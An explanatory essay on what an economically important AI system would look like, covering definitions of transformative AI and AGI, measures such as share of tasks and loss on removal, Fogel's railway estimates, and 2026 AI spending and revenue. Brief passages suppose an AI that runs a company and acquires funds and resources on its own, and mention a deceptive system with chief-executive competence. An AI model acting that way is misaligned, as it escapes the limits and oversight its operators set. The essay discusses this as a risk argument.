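# What an economically important AI system would look like, and why it is hard to picture

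## The question and where it comes from

An AI system is economically important if losing it, changing its price, or making it work much better or worse would greatly change total economic output. Many hopeful and fearful arguments about the future of AI concern systems that do a large share of the economy's work, but the people who make these arguments rarely say what such a system would be. It could be a single program or thousands of them, and it could be a tool that workers use or something closer to their employer.

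Howie Lempel put the question to Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has long urged people to work on AI risk. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) records Garfinkel's objection that the best-known case for worry, made in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, depends on a particular path of AI development. For some years, AI consists of narrow programs that have little effect on the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, a single machine appears that is about as smart as a person along most dimensions. Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's name for this scenario, the "brain in a box", and thought something more gradual and harder to describe was perhaps more likely. If development is gradual and powerful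 systems arrive before human-level AI, it should be possible to describe some of them, so Lempel asked for examples.

Garfinkel replied that it was "probably pretty difficult to paint any really specific picture". He suggested starting with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' record of the work people do, crossing off many of the entries, and assuming that AI either does those tasks or makes them pointless. The next step was to add abilities that no human has, such as making deepfakes (convincing fake images and video). Large parts of scientific research might run automatically, politicians might rely on AI far more than they did at the time, and machines might take over some law enforcement and arbitration. Lempel asked whether to picture something like self-driving cars in one industry after another. Garfinkel agreed to some extent, but said the picture would probably mislead, since automation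 also creates work and products that weren't on any list. His procedure identifies work that people might stop doing, but doesn't describe the AI systems that would do it.

Some of the vagueness reflects when the conversation was recorded. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel dated the recording to about a year before its release in July 2020, well before most people had used a chatbot. In an earlier talk on the subject, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) started from the idea that AI might matter as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions and asked how that should affect people's present decisions.

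The question remained open even as chatbots improved. In January 2023 a researcher posted an essay on an AI safety forum about whether future systems will have "objectives" in any useful sense. The essay mentioned powerful AI systems made of large neural networks, and a reader asked for an example of a task such a system would do and how it would do it. The researcher listed several tasks: designing a more efficient fusion reactor, predicting the overall consequences of a minimum wage law, building a system that discovers drugs, tailoring lessons to individual students, and acting as a personal assistant. The researcher had not thought much about how the system would do them, but guessed that it would work roughly as humans do, with some differences because it is digital.

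The reader then asked a sharper question. Human engineers work within a budget that someone else sets, and nobody expects them to raise more money, so would the AI have the same limits? The author said it would in those examples, but that it was just as easy to imagine an AI running a fusion company, leaving the reactor design to a second AI while it managed resources and acquired more. An AI with a set budget resembles engineering software, which is very different from one that borrows, hires and competes. The phrase "powerful AI system" had covered both, so nobody had needed to specify which kind they meant.

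In another exchange, a reader asked what "alignment training", meaning training that gets a system to behave as its developers intend, would look like in practice. The reader guessed that someone might run a non-profit organisation for a while with software tracking every keystroke and mouse movement, or that the AI might write plans for people to grade. The reader was also unsure whether other people had in mind an AI chief executive or something confined to one domain, and said that not knowing was a bottleneck in thinking about many related subjects. The person who replied guessed that the training would be something like existing methods of human feedback, in which a system attempts varied tasks and people choose the reward, but didn't say what job the system would do afterwards. Two informal exchanges prove little about how clearly a whole field thinks, but they show that even some people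 who follow the subject closely are unsure what others have in mind.

### Models, copies and agents

Part of the trouble is that "an AI" can mean at least three things.

A model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text or images as numbers and combines them with its own stored numbers, called parameters, to produce a result. In a language model, the result is a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the input and runs the function again, building a long answer piece by piece. During training, a computer compares the model's output with a target, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Later rounds may reward whole answers or finished pieces of work. The trained model is a file of parameters that does nothing until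 a computer runs it.

A copy is one running instance of a trained model. A company can run a million copies at once, each working on a different customer's documents. All of them share the same learned parameters, so they share any skills and faults that training produced. Engineers often run many conversations through one loaded set of parameters to save hardware, so copies are better counted as separate streams of work than as machines. The developer pays for training once per model, but each copy adds computing costs.

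An agent is a model set up with tools and memory so that it can carry out a series of actions. The tools might be a web browser, a code editor or a firm's payment system. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, executes the action the model produces, adds the outcome to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a signal that the task is finished, a spending limit is reached or a person stops it. So the same model can answer questions in one product and order stock for a warehouse in another. In the fusion example, most people would call the chief executive and the reactor designer two AI systems, whether they were models from rival developers or two copies of one model with different instructions.

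### Tasks and total output

On the economic side, the basic unit is the task, a piece of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as reviewing a contract. A job is made up of many tasks. A lawyer reviews contracts, but also negotiates, reassures clients and appears in court. If software takes over the reviewing, the remaining job is different and may or may not still need a full-time lawyer. Garfinkel's crossing-off exercise is about tasks in this sense.

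Economists usually measure a country's total output by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a given period, normally a quarter or a year. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. Suppose a tenant pays a lawyer $2,000 to fight an eviction, and the lawyer spends $50 of that on an AI service that reads the lease. The case adds $2,000 to GDP, not $2,050, because the tenant's bill already includes the AI. If the AI company is abroad, the $50 is an import, and the case adds $1,950. Unpaid work, such as caring for a parent at home, is not counted.

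### Transformative AI and AGI

Two terms do most of the work in discussions of very powerful AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three routes, any one of which is enough:

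- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives a change of that size.
- AI that could perform, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- AI technology that is itself the main driver of the change, for instance in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

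Karnofsky acknowledged that the detailed definition is "far from precise" and that neither definition strictly implies the other. The condition based on jobs also uses a fixed list of tasks from 2016, so AI could meet it while most people still have work, doing things that few people did in 2016.

The definitions deliberately leave open whether the AI resembles a person. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. The definitions are much stricter about how large a change the AI must cause. Open Philanthropy later published a brief note just to stress that it meant an extremely large change, because other people use "transformative technology" for much smaller ones.

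In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions of transformative AI used by scholars, including Karnofsky's, and judged all four somewhat ambiguous. One covered any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a very wide range. They proposed separating three levels of change. At the lowest level, a technology permanently changes one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers. The middle level covers technologies like electricity, which spread through most of the economy and have many uses and knock-on effects. The highest level covers the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted world GDP and war-making capacity over some four thousand years and found that no other technological change had altered both trends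 as the industrial revolution did. Changes at all three levels are "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo them even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Removing electricity now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people.

Karnofsky's term applies only to the top level. It also overlaps less with economic importance than one might expect. AI that added a few per cent to GDP would be economically important but far less so than an industrial revolution. An autonomous weapon could transform international politics with little effect on the national accounts.

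Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do, but definitions vary enough that it matters which one is used. The definition with the most money behind it is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, again gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but does not define AGI.

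OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how vague the charter's wording is. Under their partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived, so both companies needed a way to tell when it had. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes their attempts to find one. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* made its revenue-share payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. The profit test was specific, but it measured profit rather than ability. A chatbot could pass by selling enough advertising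 even if it was worse than people at most work, and a system that outperformed everyone could fail because its owner gave it away.

All these definitions define AI by its effects or its abilities. The charter comes closest to describing a form, since "highly autonomous" excludes a tool that waits for a person at every step. But the charter could be satisfied by one model running in millions of copies, or by ten thousand specialised systems from different companies, each outperforming humans at its own part of the work. Either arrangement could also meet the jobs criterion in Karnofsky's definition.

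This matters because many arguments about risk depend on the form a system takes. One is that a capable system will try to acquire money and computing power because they help with almost any goal. That is a natural worry about an agent that runs a fusion company and may raise its own funds, but a strained one about a program that reads a lease and stops. How far a single fault spreads depends on how many copies share a model, and how much warning people get depends partly on what weaker systems were doing beforehand. Garfinkel told Lempel that machine learning researchers are often put off by the risk arguments because nobody can describe the danger in concrete terms, as people can with pandemics or climate change. Garfinkel thought their suspicion was reasonable, but no substitute for finding the mistake in the argument. However, one participant in the discussion of *Quick thoughts on scalable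 oversight* argued that whether systems are smart enough to be a chief executive matters more than whether anyone tries to employ them as one, because the danger comes from a deceptive system with that level of competence. This is a fair objection to worrying about job titles, but it assumes that one system will have a chief executive's whole range of abilities, which is also a guess about form.

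## What "economically important" can mean

Karnofsky's jobs criterion and OpenAI's charter both set a bar for how much of the economy's work AI can do. That is one way to judge whether AI is economically important. There are at least three others, and they can give very different answers about the same AI. The four measures are:

- Share of tasks: the fraction of the economy's work, weighted by what it cost before AI, that AI now performs.
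- Share of spending: the fraction of total spending that goes to work performed by AI.
- Loss on removal: the fall in output if AI vanished and people used the next best method.
- Contribution to growth: the part of a year's growth in output that comes from AI getting cheaper, better or more widely used during that year.

The share of tasks needs weights because a raw count depends on how finely someone divides the work. "Half of all tasks" is hard to interpret if answering an email counts the same as designing a bridge. Weighting tasks by what they cost before AI fixes this, but it gives no weight to work that nobody did then. It also matters whether AI does the work or only could. If AI can review contracts as well as a lawyer but lawyers still review nine in ten themselves, AI's share of that task is one tenth.

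### From tasks to spending

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give a formula that connects the share of tasks to the share of spending. Their working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models. They treat the economy as a huge collection of task instances, where an instance is a single performance of a task, such as the review of one contract. The share of total spending that goes to any one kind of work is

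s = ω(c/P)^(1−σ)

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the work's share of total spending now.
- ω (omega) is its share of total spending before AI.
- c is what a unit of the work costs now, in units chosen so that every kind of work cost 1 before AI.
- P is the cost of a unit of total output, averaged over all kinds of work. It equals [Σωc^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)), where Σ means adding up over every kind of work.
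- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers replace one kind of work with another when relative prices change. If one kind becomes 1% cheaper relative to the rest, people buy about σ% more of it relative to the rest.

When something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it. If σ is below 1, the increase is too small to make up for the lower price, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. If σ is above 1, they buy so much more that the share rises.

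Suppose AI performs half of all tasks at one hundredth of the old cost. With σ = 0.5, the hundredfold fall in relative price raises the relative quantity by a factor of √100, or 10. People then use ten times as much AI work as other work, at a hundredth of the price, so they spend a tenth as much on it. AI's share of spending is 1/11, or about 9%.

The loss on removal comes from P. With the same numbers, P is (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1)², or about 0.30. A unit of output costs 30% of what it used to, so the same workers, machines and land produce about 3.3 times as much. If AI vanished and everyone went back to the old methods, output would fall from 3.3 to 1, a loss of about 70%. Here is the same calculation for three values of σ:

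| σ | Share of tasks | Share of spending | Output (before AI = 1) | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% | 3.3 | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 50.5 | 98% |

(At σ = 1 the formula for P breaks down, and a weighted geometric average takes its place.)

AI can be responsible for 70% of output while accounting for only 9% of spending because it frees up resources. Before AI, half of the economy's workers and equipment did the tasks that AI now does. Afterwards, 91% of all resources go to the other half of the work, which produces 1.8 times as much as before, while the automated half produces 18 times as much. Most spending goes to the human work because it is scarce, but much of the gain exists only because AI freed people to do that work.

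This example makes strong assumptions: total resources stay fixed and move freely between tasks, the old methods still work at their old cost, and σ stays the same however far prices move. If the people who knew the old methods had retired, the loss would exceed 70%, at least for some years. Nobody has measured σ over a hundredfold fall in price. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which they trace to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, but they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. So economists could agree completely on which tasks AI will do and at what cost, and still disagree about whether AI will account for a small share of spending or most of it.

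AI's contribution to growth depends on how long the rise in output takes, which the table leaves out. If output rose from 1 to 3.3 over five years, AI would add about 27% a year, compared with 3% if the rise took forty years. Once costs stopped falling, AI would add nothing to growth, yet removing it would still reduce output by 70%. Even if AI became completely free, output would rise by only about 21% more, since the other half of the work would cost as much as before.

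Economists can approximate this measure with Hulten's theorem, which multiplies a technology's share of spending by the proportional fall in its costs to estimate the gain in the whole economy's productivity. The approximation works well for small changes, but for large ones the result depends on whether the share is measured before or after the change. In the example with σ = 0.5, the share before AI (50%) implies that output grows by a factor of 10, and the share afterwards (9%) implies a factor of about 1.5. The true factor is 3.3. Multiplying AI's current share of spending by an enormous future improvement is therefore likely to give a badly wrong estimate.

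### Baumol's cost disease

When σ is below 1, the economy follows a pattern that the economist William Baumol observed in 1967. Industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of GDP, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share. In farming, for example, machines and fertiliser made food cheap, but people spent the savings on things like schooling and medical care rather than eating ten times as much. This is known as Baumol's cost disease, because the slowly improving industries become relatively expensive.

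*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the idea to automation. Automating more kinds of work raises the automated share of GDP, but the work that machines already do keeps getting cheaper, which lowers it. In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the economy approaches full automation. The automated share of GDP rises to about a third and stays there. Workers still receive about two thirds of all income, even as their share of the tasks falls toward zero. Growth is steady throughout, because it depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

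Aghion and colleagues' result depends on σ staying below 1 and on the pace of automation they chose, and they say economists don't know enough about how automation proceeds to determine which of the competing effects is stronger. Still, the result rules out the common inference that a technology with a small or falling share of GDP is unimportant, since a very successful technology can have such a share.

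Americans' electricity bills, for example, come to something like 2% of GDP. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that removing electricity would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. The first is a measure of spending and the second is a judgment about the harm of losing electricity. They can both be true because electricity is cheap and there is no good substitute for most of what it does.

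Horses are closer to the opposite case. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that horses did a much larger share of the economy's tasks before motor vehicles displaced them. Spending on horses has since risen and fallen with technology and taste, but it hasn't approached zero, because people still pay for riding and racing. Losing every horse tomorrow would devastate their owners but barely change output.

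### Fogel's railways

Economic historians have been arguing about loss on removal since the 1960s, mostly over railways. Many of them had taken it for granted that railways were indispensable to American growth, and Robert Fogel set out to check. Fogel's measure, the social saving, is the extra amount that people would have had to pay to ship the same goods between the same places without railways. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, reviews the method and the long dispute over it. In its simplest form,

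social saving = (old cost − new cost) × quantity now

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel studied the year 1890 and found that the social saving from railroads depended heavily on what would have replaced them. If the only alternative had been horse-drawn wagons, the saving would have been more than a third of national income. But canals were far cheaper than wagons, and with canals available, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was only about 1% of national income.

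Shorter journeys within regions were harder, because many farms were far from any canal. Using detailed maps and checking the gradients, Fogel laid out 37 extra canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that Americans might have built instead. Fogel also assumed that people would have improved more roads and abandoned some remote farmland. With these adjustments, the saving on journeys within regions fell to as little as 0.8% of gross national product (a measure similar to GDP). Without them, a rough extension to all freight gave at most 4.7%. Neither estimate included passengers.

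Fogel's argument also explains why heavy use is weak evidence of importance. If railways had been slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, everyone would have switched to them and society would have gained almost nothing. Albert Fishlow, who made similar estimates for an earlier period, found that the main trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the total saving, despite carrying much of the traffic. These lines tended to follow routes that already had good canals, while the valuable lines replaced wagons. Similarly, if AI were only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced, it could do a large share of tasks and removing it would still cause only a small loss.

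Critics thought Fogel's figure was wrong, but they disagreed about the direction. Boyd and Walton objected that it assumed people would have shipped and travelled just as much at the old prices. Allowing for the journeys people would have skipped cut the estimated saving on passenger travel by 45%, and Fogel later accepted the point. Leunig shows that this error grows with the size of the fall in price. In the worked AI example with σ = 0.5, producing the new quantities by the old methods would take ten times the economy's resources, which implies a social saving of nine times national income, yet output rose only to 3.3 times its old level. Fogel's method was a reasonable way to put an upper limit on the value of railways, but it would need changing for a technology that cuts costs a hundredfold.

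On the other side, Paul David argued that cheap transport had let other industries grow and become more efficient, and that these gains might be ten times the social saving. David gave no examples, but Leunig suggests Sears, whose 1897 catalogue had 786 pages and whose mail order business would have been hard to run by canal boat.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates a related effect, using census records of manufacturing in each US county. It finds that factories were generally too small, in the sense that an extra dollar spent on materials or workers would have produced more than a dollar of output. Possible reasons include high markups and difficulty borrowing. When railways gave a county access to more customers and suppliers, its factories expanded, and the economy gained because the added output was worth more than the added inputs cost, a gain that Fogel's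 method leaves out.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, US productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower, on top of a 2.7% loss from higher transport costs, a figure they take from Fogel. This assumes the US population would have been the same. If fewer people had come because the country was poorer, they estimate the loss would have been 27%. They also find that the railway companies captured only 7% of the social benefit of their investment, so the companies' earnings greatly understated the railways' value.

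After sixty years of work on a technology with excellent records, the estimates still range from less than 5% to more than 25%. Estimates for AI are unlikely to be any better. The question also needs more care than it usually gets, because "removing AI" could mean several things. If one company's model disappeared, its customers would switch to a rival's and might lose very little. If all AI disappeared overnight, they would have to rely on older software and whichever people still remembered how to do the work.

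### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use their model to work out what three scenarios for AI would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030. Each scenario sets how much of the economy's work AI can do, how often people use it for that work, how much it lowers costs, and how often it replaces a worker outright. In the middle scenario, AI can do 30% of tasks and people use it 40% of the times those tasks come up, so its share of tasks is 12%. Tasks are weighted by wages, so this means 12% of the work that people were paid to do before AI. All three scenarios start from a share of about 1.4% in mid-2026.

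| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* compared one of these futures to the arrival of the internet and another to the internet and electricity arriving together. The extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, has no precedent.

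The link between tasks and GDP is less direct than it looks in the table. In the substantial scenario, AI makes each instance about 36% cheaper, which is 0.45 on the model's logarithmic scale. Labour accounts for 60% of spending, so Hulten's theorem gives a productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from investment. AI makes capital such as computers more profitable, so people build more of it, and by 2030 the capital stock is 14% larger than it would have been. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by between 21% and 43%, depending on the assumption about how easily investors can add capital.

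The four measures also give different figures in the extreme scenario, and any of them could accurately be reported as the size of AI's role in the economy. AI does 30% of the tasks that people used to do. By the spending formula, the work that AI does entirely on its own accounts for about 12% of total spending. Removing AI would reduce GDP by about a quarter if the economy simply returned to the path without AI, though a sudden removal would probably be worse at first because many office workers would already have changed occupation. AI also adds about 13 percentage points to that year's growth.

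The researchers also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Participants estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new occupation. The typical participant expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Opinions varied a lot, with 39% expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40% saying it never would.

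The researchers used the model to calculate GDP from each participant's answers. The median result was 8.6% above the path without AI, very close to the substantial scenario. This is weaker support for that scenario than it looks, because only 3,259 people answered all five parts and the result depends on how the survey asked about AI's abilities. Office and professional workers also estimated what share of their own working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well by 2030. Their median answer was 27%, while their answers about the eight listed tasks implied 71%, so people seem to find it easier to believe that AI will do other people's jobs than their own. If 27% were right for all such work, AI would be able to do about 17% of the economy's tasks, which is less than even the modest scenario assumes.

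Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the middle one is not a best guess. The scenarios leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. They also leave out recessions, financial crises, catastrophic risks from AI, and the possibility that AI speeds up research on AI itself. Some of these omissions would make the extreme scenario too mild, and others would make all three too optimistic.

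### Growth thresholds

Some definitions of transformative AI are based on how much it adds to economic growth. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, quotes his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who defines it as AI that makes gross world product (the GDP of the whole world) grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. The report itself is about "explosive growth", which means more than 30% a year. The world economy doubles in about 23 years if it grows 3% a year, and in less than three years at 30%.

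A number like this is much easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution. However, it mixes up how much AI changes the economy with how fast the change happens. The AI in the worked example, with σ = 0.5, would be transformative by Cotra's definition if it arrived over five years, but far from transformative if it arrived over forty, although the economy would end up the same in both cases. The extreme scenario for 2030, with 15% growth in one country, doesn't meet the definition either.

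Trammell and Korinek avoid a growth number. In their definition, AI is transformative if it lets capital replace labour well enough to drive growth on its own. At present, machines need people to work with them, so adding more machines to the same number of workers brings less and less. Rich countries have kept growing at around 2% a year per person by making workers more productive, and workers' share of income has stayed roughly constant. If machines could do everything that workers do, they could also build more machines, and labour would no longer hold growth back. In the simplest version,

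Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how productive each of them is. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Output then grows quickly even if A never improves, as long as people keep investing, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

The condition concerns how easily capital can replace labour across the whole economy, which is a different elasticity from σ. Even if buyers remained reluctant to substitute one kind of work for another, that wouldn't protect workers if machines could do every kind. Land and other natural resources would still slow growth. If these resources received 5% of all income, full automation would raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold in the model, which is about enough to reach Cotra's threshold from today's 2%.

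*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses "transformative AI" for systems that come close to mastering all the cognitive work people can do, including tasks that don't exist yet. This is more demanding than Karnofsky's list, which covers only the jobs of 2016, but it doesn't require robots. In the Anthropic Institute's model, today's cognitive work made up about 37% of total spending before AI. If AI did all of that work at a hundredth of the old cost, with σ = 0.5 and fixed resources, output would rise to about 2.3 times its old level, or between 8% and 9% a year over ten years. Unless it also set off a huge wave of investment, an AI that had mastered all office work and science would therefore produce less than half the growth Cotra's threshold requires.

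## AI's economic role in 2026

AI in late 2026 is a long way from doing all office work, but it already involves very large sums of money. Most of that money goes into data centres, chips and the power to run them. The value of the work AI does for its users so far looks much smaller than this spending. None of the four measures covers infrastructure spending, which is behind most of the headlines about AI and economic growth.

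### Building AI

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment that fill them, at about $840 billion a year. That is around 2.5% of GDP, a larger share than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached. Companies announced plans for over $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, compared with nearly $300 billion in 2024. These figures come from 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

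Much less of this spending ends up in US GDP, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers, $90 million of it on imported hardware. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $90 million, and GDP rises by only $10 million.

In October 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, estimated that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment had grown at 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. James Hamilton pointed out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI's net contribution to growth was more modest because so much of the equipment was imported. Growth had picked up from the previous quarter mainly because firms had added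 to their stocks of unsold goods.

After the BEA revised its figures in November, Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software had added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips had subtracted. The direct contribution was therefore close to zero by this calculation. These categories are only a rough guide to AI, since they include office laptops and payroll software and leave out data centre buildings.

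National accounts also can't show what would have happened without the boom. To estimate that, Furman used the Federal Reserve's own model of the US economy, which has 284 equations. The simulation covers only spending above its 2015–2022 trend and assumes that 75% of it goes on imports. Depending on what is included, the size of the boom in the third quarter of 2026 could be any of these:

| What is counted | Share of US GDP |
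|---|---|
| All spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment | 2.5% |
| Spending above the earlier trend | 1.3% |
| Rise in GDP caused by that extra spending | 0.3% |
| Rise in GDP when the AI stock market boom is included | 0.6% |

The stock market affects the economy because people spend more when their shares go up. But the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which holds back house building and other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Some of the money going into AI would therefore probably have gone into something else.

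The import share is uncertain. Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data centre spending goes on imports. Applied to Furman's 1.3%, that would leave about 0.65% of GDP for American producers, about twice the 0.3% left under Furman's assumption. That 0.3% built up over more than two years, so it added less than 0.2 percentage points to growth in a typical year. A correct reading of the same data could lead someone to say either that AI investment is driving the economy or that it has added almost nothing.

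Furman's model implies that if the construction boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be unpleasant but much milder than a recession. We would also learn little from it about how useful AI is, because a country that built a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and never switched them on would get much the same boost to GDP during construction.

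### What the companies sell

Most AI in use comes from a few general-purpose models. Carollo and colleagues describe a US industry dominated by a handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. Models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly, but fewer than 6% of American consumers of AI used one in March 2026. Each big developer sells roughly the same models to people and companies in two ways, either through a subscription to a chatbot or coding tool or at a price based on how much text the model processes.

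The same model can answer a question about a recipe or run as an agent for hours. Furman, for instance, worked with the Federal Reserve's model through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Agents can also work in large teams. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026). AI developers also use their own products heavily, particularly to write code and run AI research. Nobody buys that work, so it doesn't appear in their revenue.

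Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports these figures from the company's filing for a stock market listing. Much of the money comes from large customers. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*).

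OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less reliable. At the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes these numbers from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on anonymous sources. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the annual figure. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), the company adds income from current subscriptions to projected usage of its products, so some of the $50 billion is a forecast.

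Spending on AI can be roughly estimated from these revenues. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to $118 billion. That is about 0.35% of US GDP, but many of the customers are abroad, and it is about 0.1% of world output. Including Google, Microsoft and the many smaller companies that sell AI would raise the total, though some of their sales would be counted twice, because they resell models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the true total were several times higher, it would be below 1% of world output.

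Falling prices don't yet seem to be keeping the share small. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet revenue rose by $5.4 billion overall. If nothing else had changed, that would suggest an elasticity of substitution above 1. But the models also improved and new customers arrived, so these figures don't isolate the effect of price.

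Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction of software industry gross output". Gross output is total sales, without subtracting what a company spends on supplies from other companies, so it exaggerates how much the AI companies themselves produce. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, more than its revenue, and the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive computing power bought under short-term contracts.

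### How much work AI does

The best evidence on AI use comes from a quarterly survey of working-age Americans by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their job in the previous week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours, including the hours of those who never use it. Because people were also working during the hours they used AI, its share of tasks must be lower than 6.3%.

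The survey also asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the answers add up to 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.8% a year earlier. This is closer to the share of work that AI does in place of people, and it is not far from the 1.4% of tasks that Korinek and colleagues use as the starting point for their scenarios.

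The question about extra hours is almost a direct question about what would be lost if AI were removed. If AI vanished and everyone kept working the same hours, they would get about 2% less done. Labour accounts for about 60% of spending in Korinek and colleagues' model, so output would fall by roughly 1.3%. By the same reasoning, the increase in time saved over the past year added about 0.2 percentage points to growth. Both estimates are rough, and they are too high if people spend the saved time chatting or going home early, and too low if AI lets them do things they would never have attempted without it.

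In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that the gains from AI seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, more than from cutting costs. A firm that uses AI to design a better product may not save any hours. The executives also thought productivity had risen by more than their firms' measured results showed, so their impressions should be treated with some caution.

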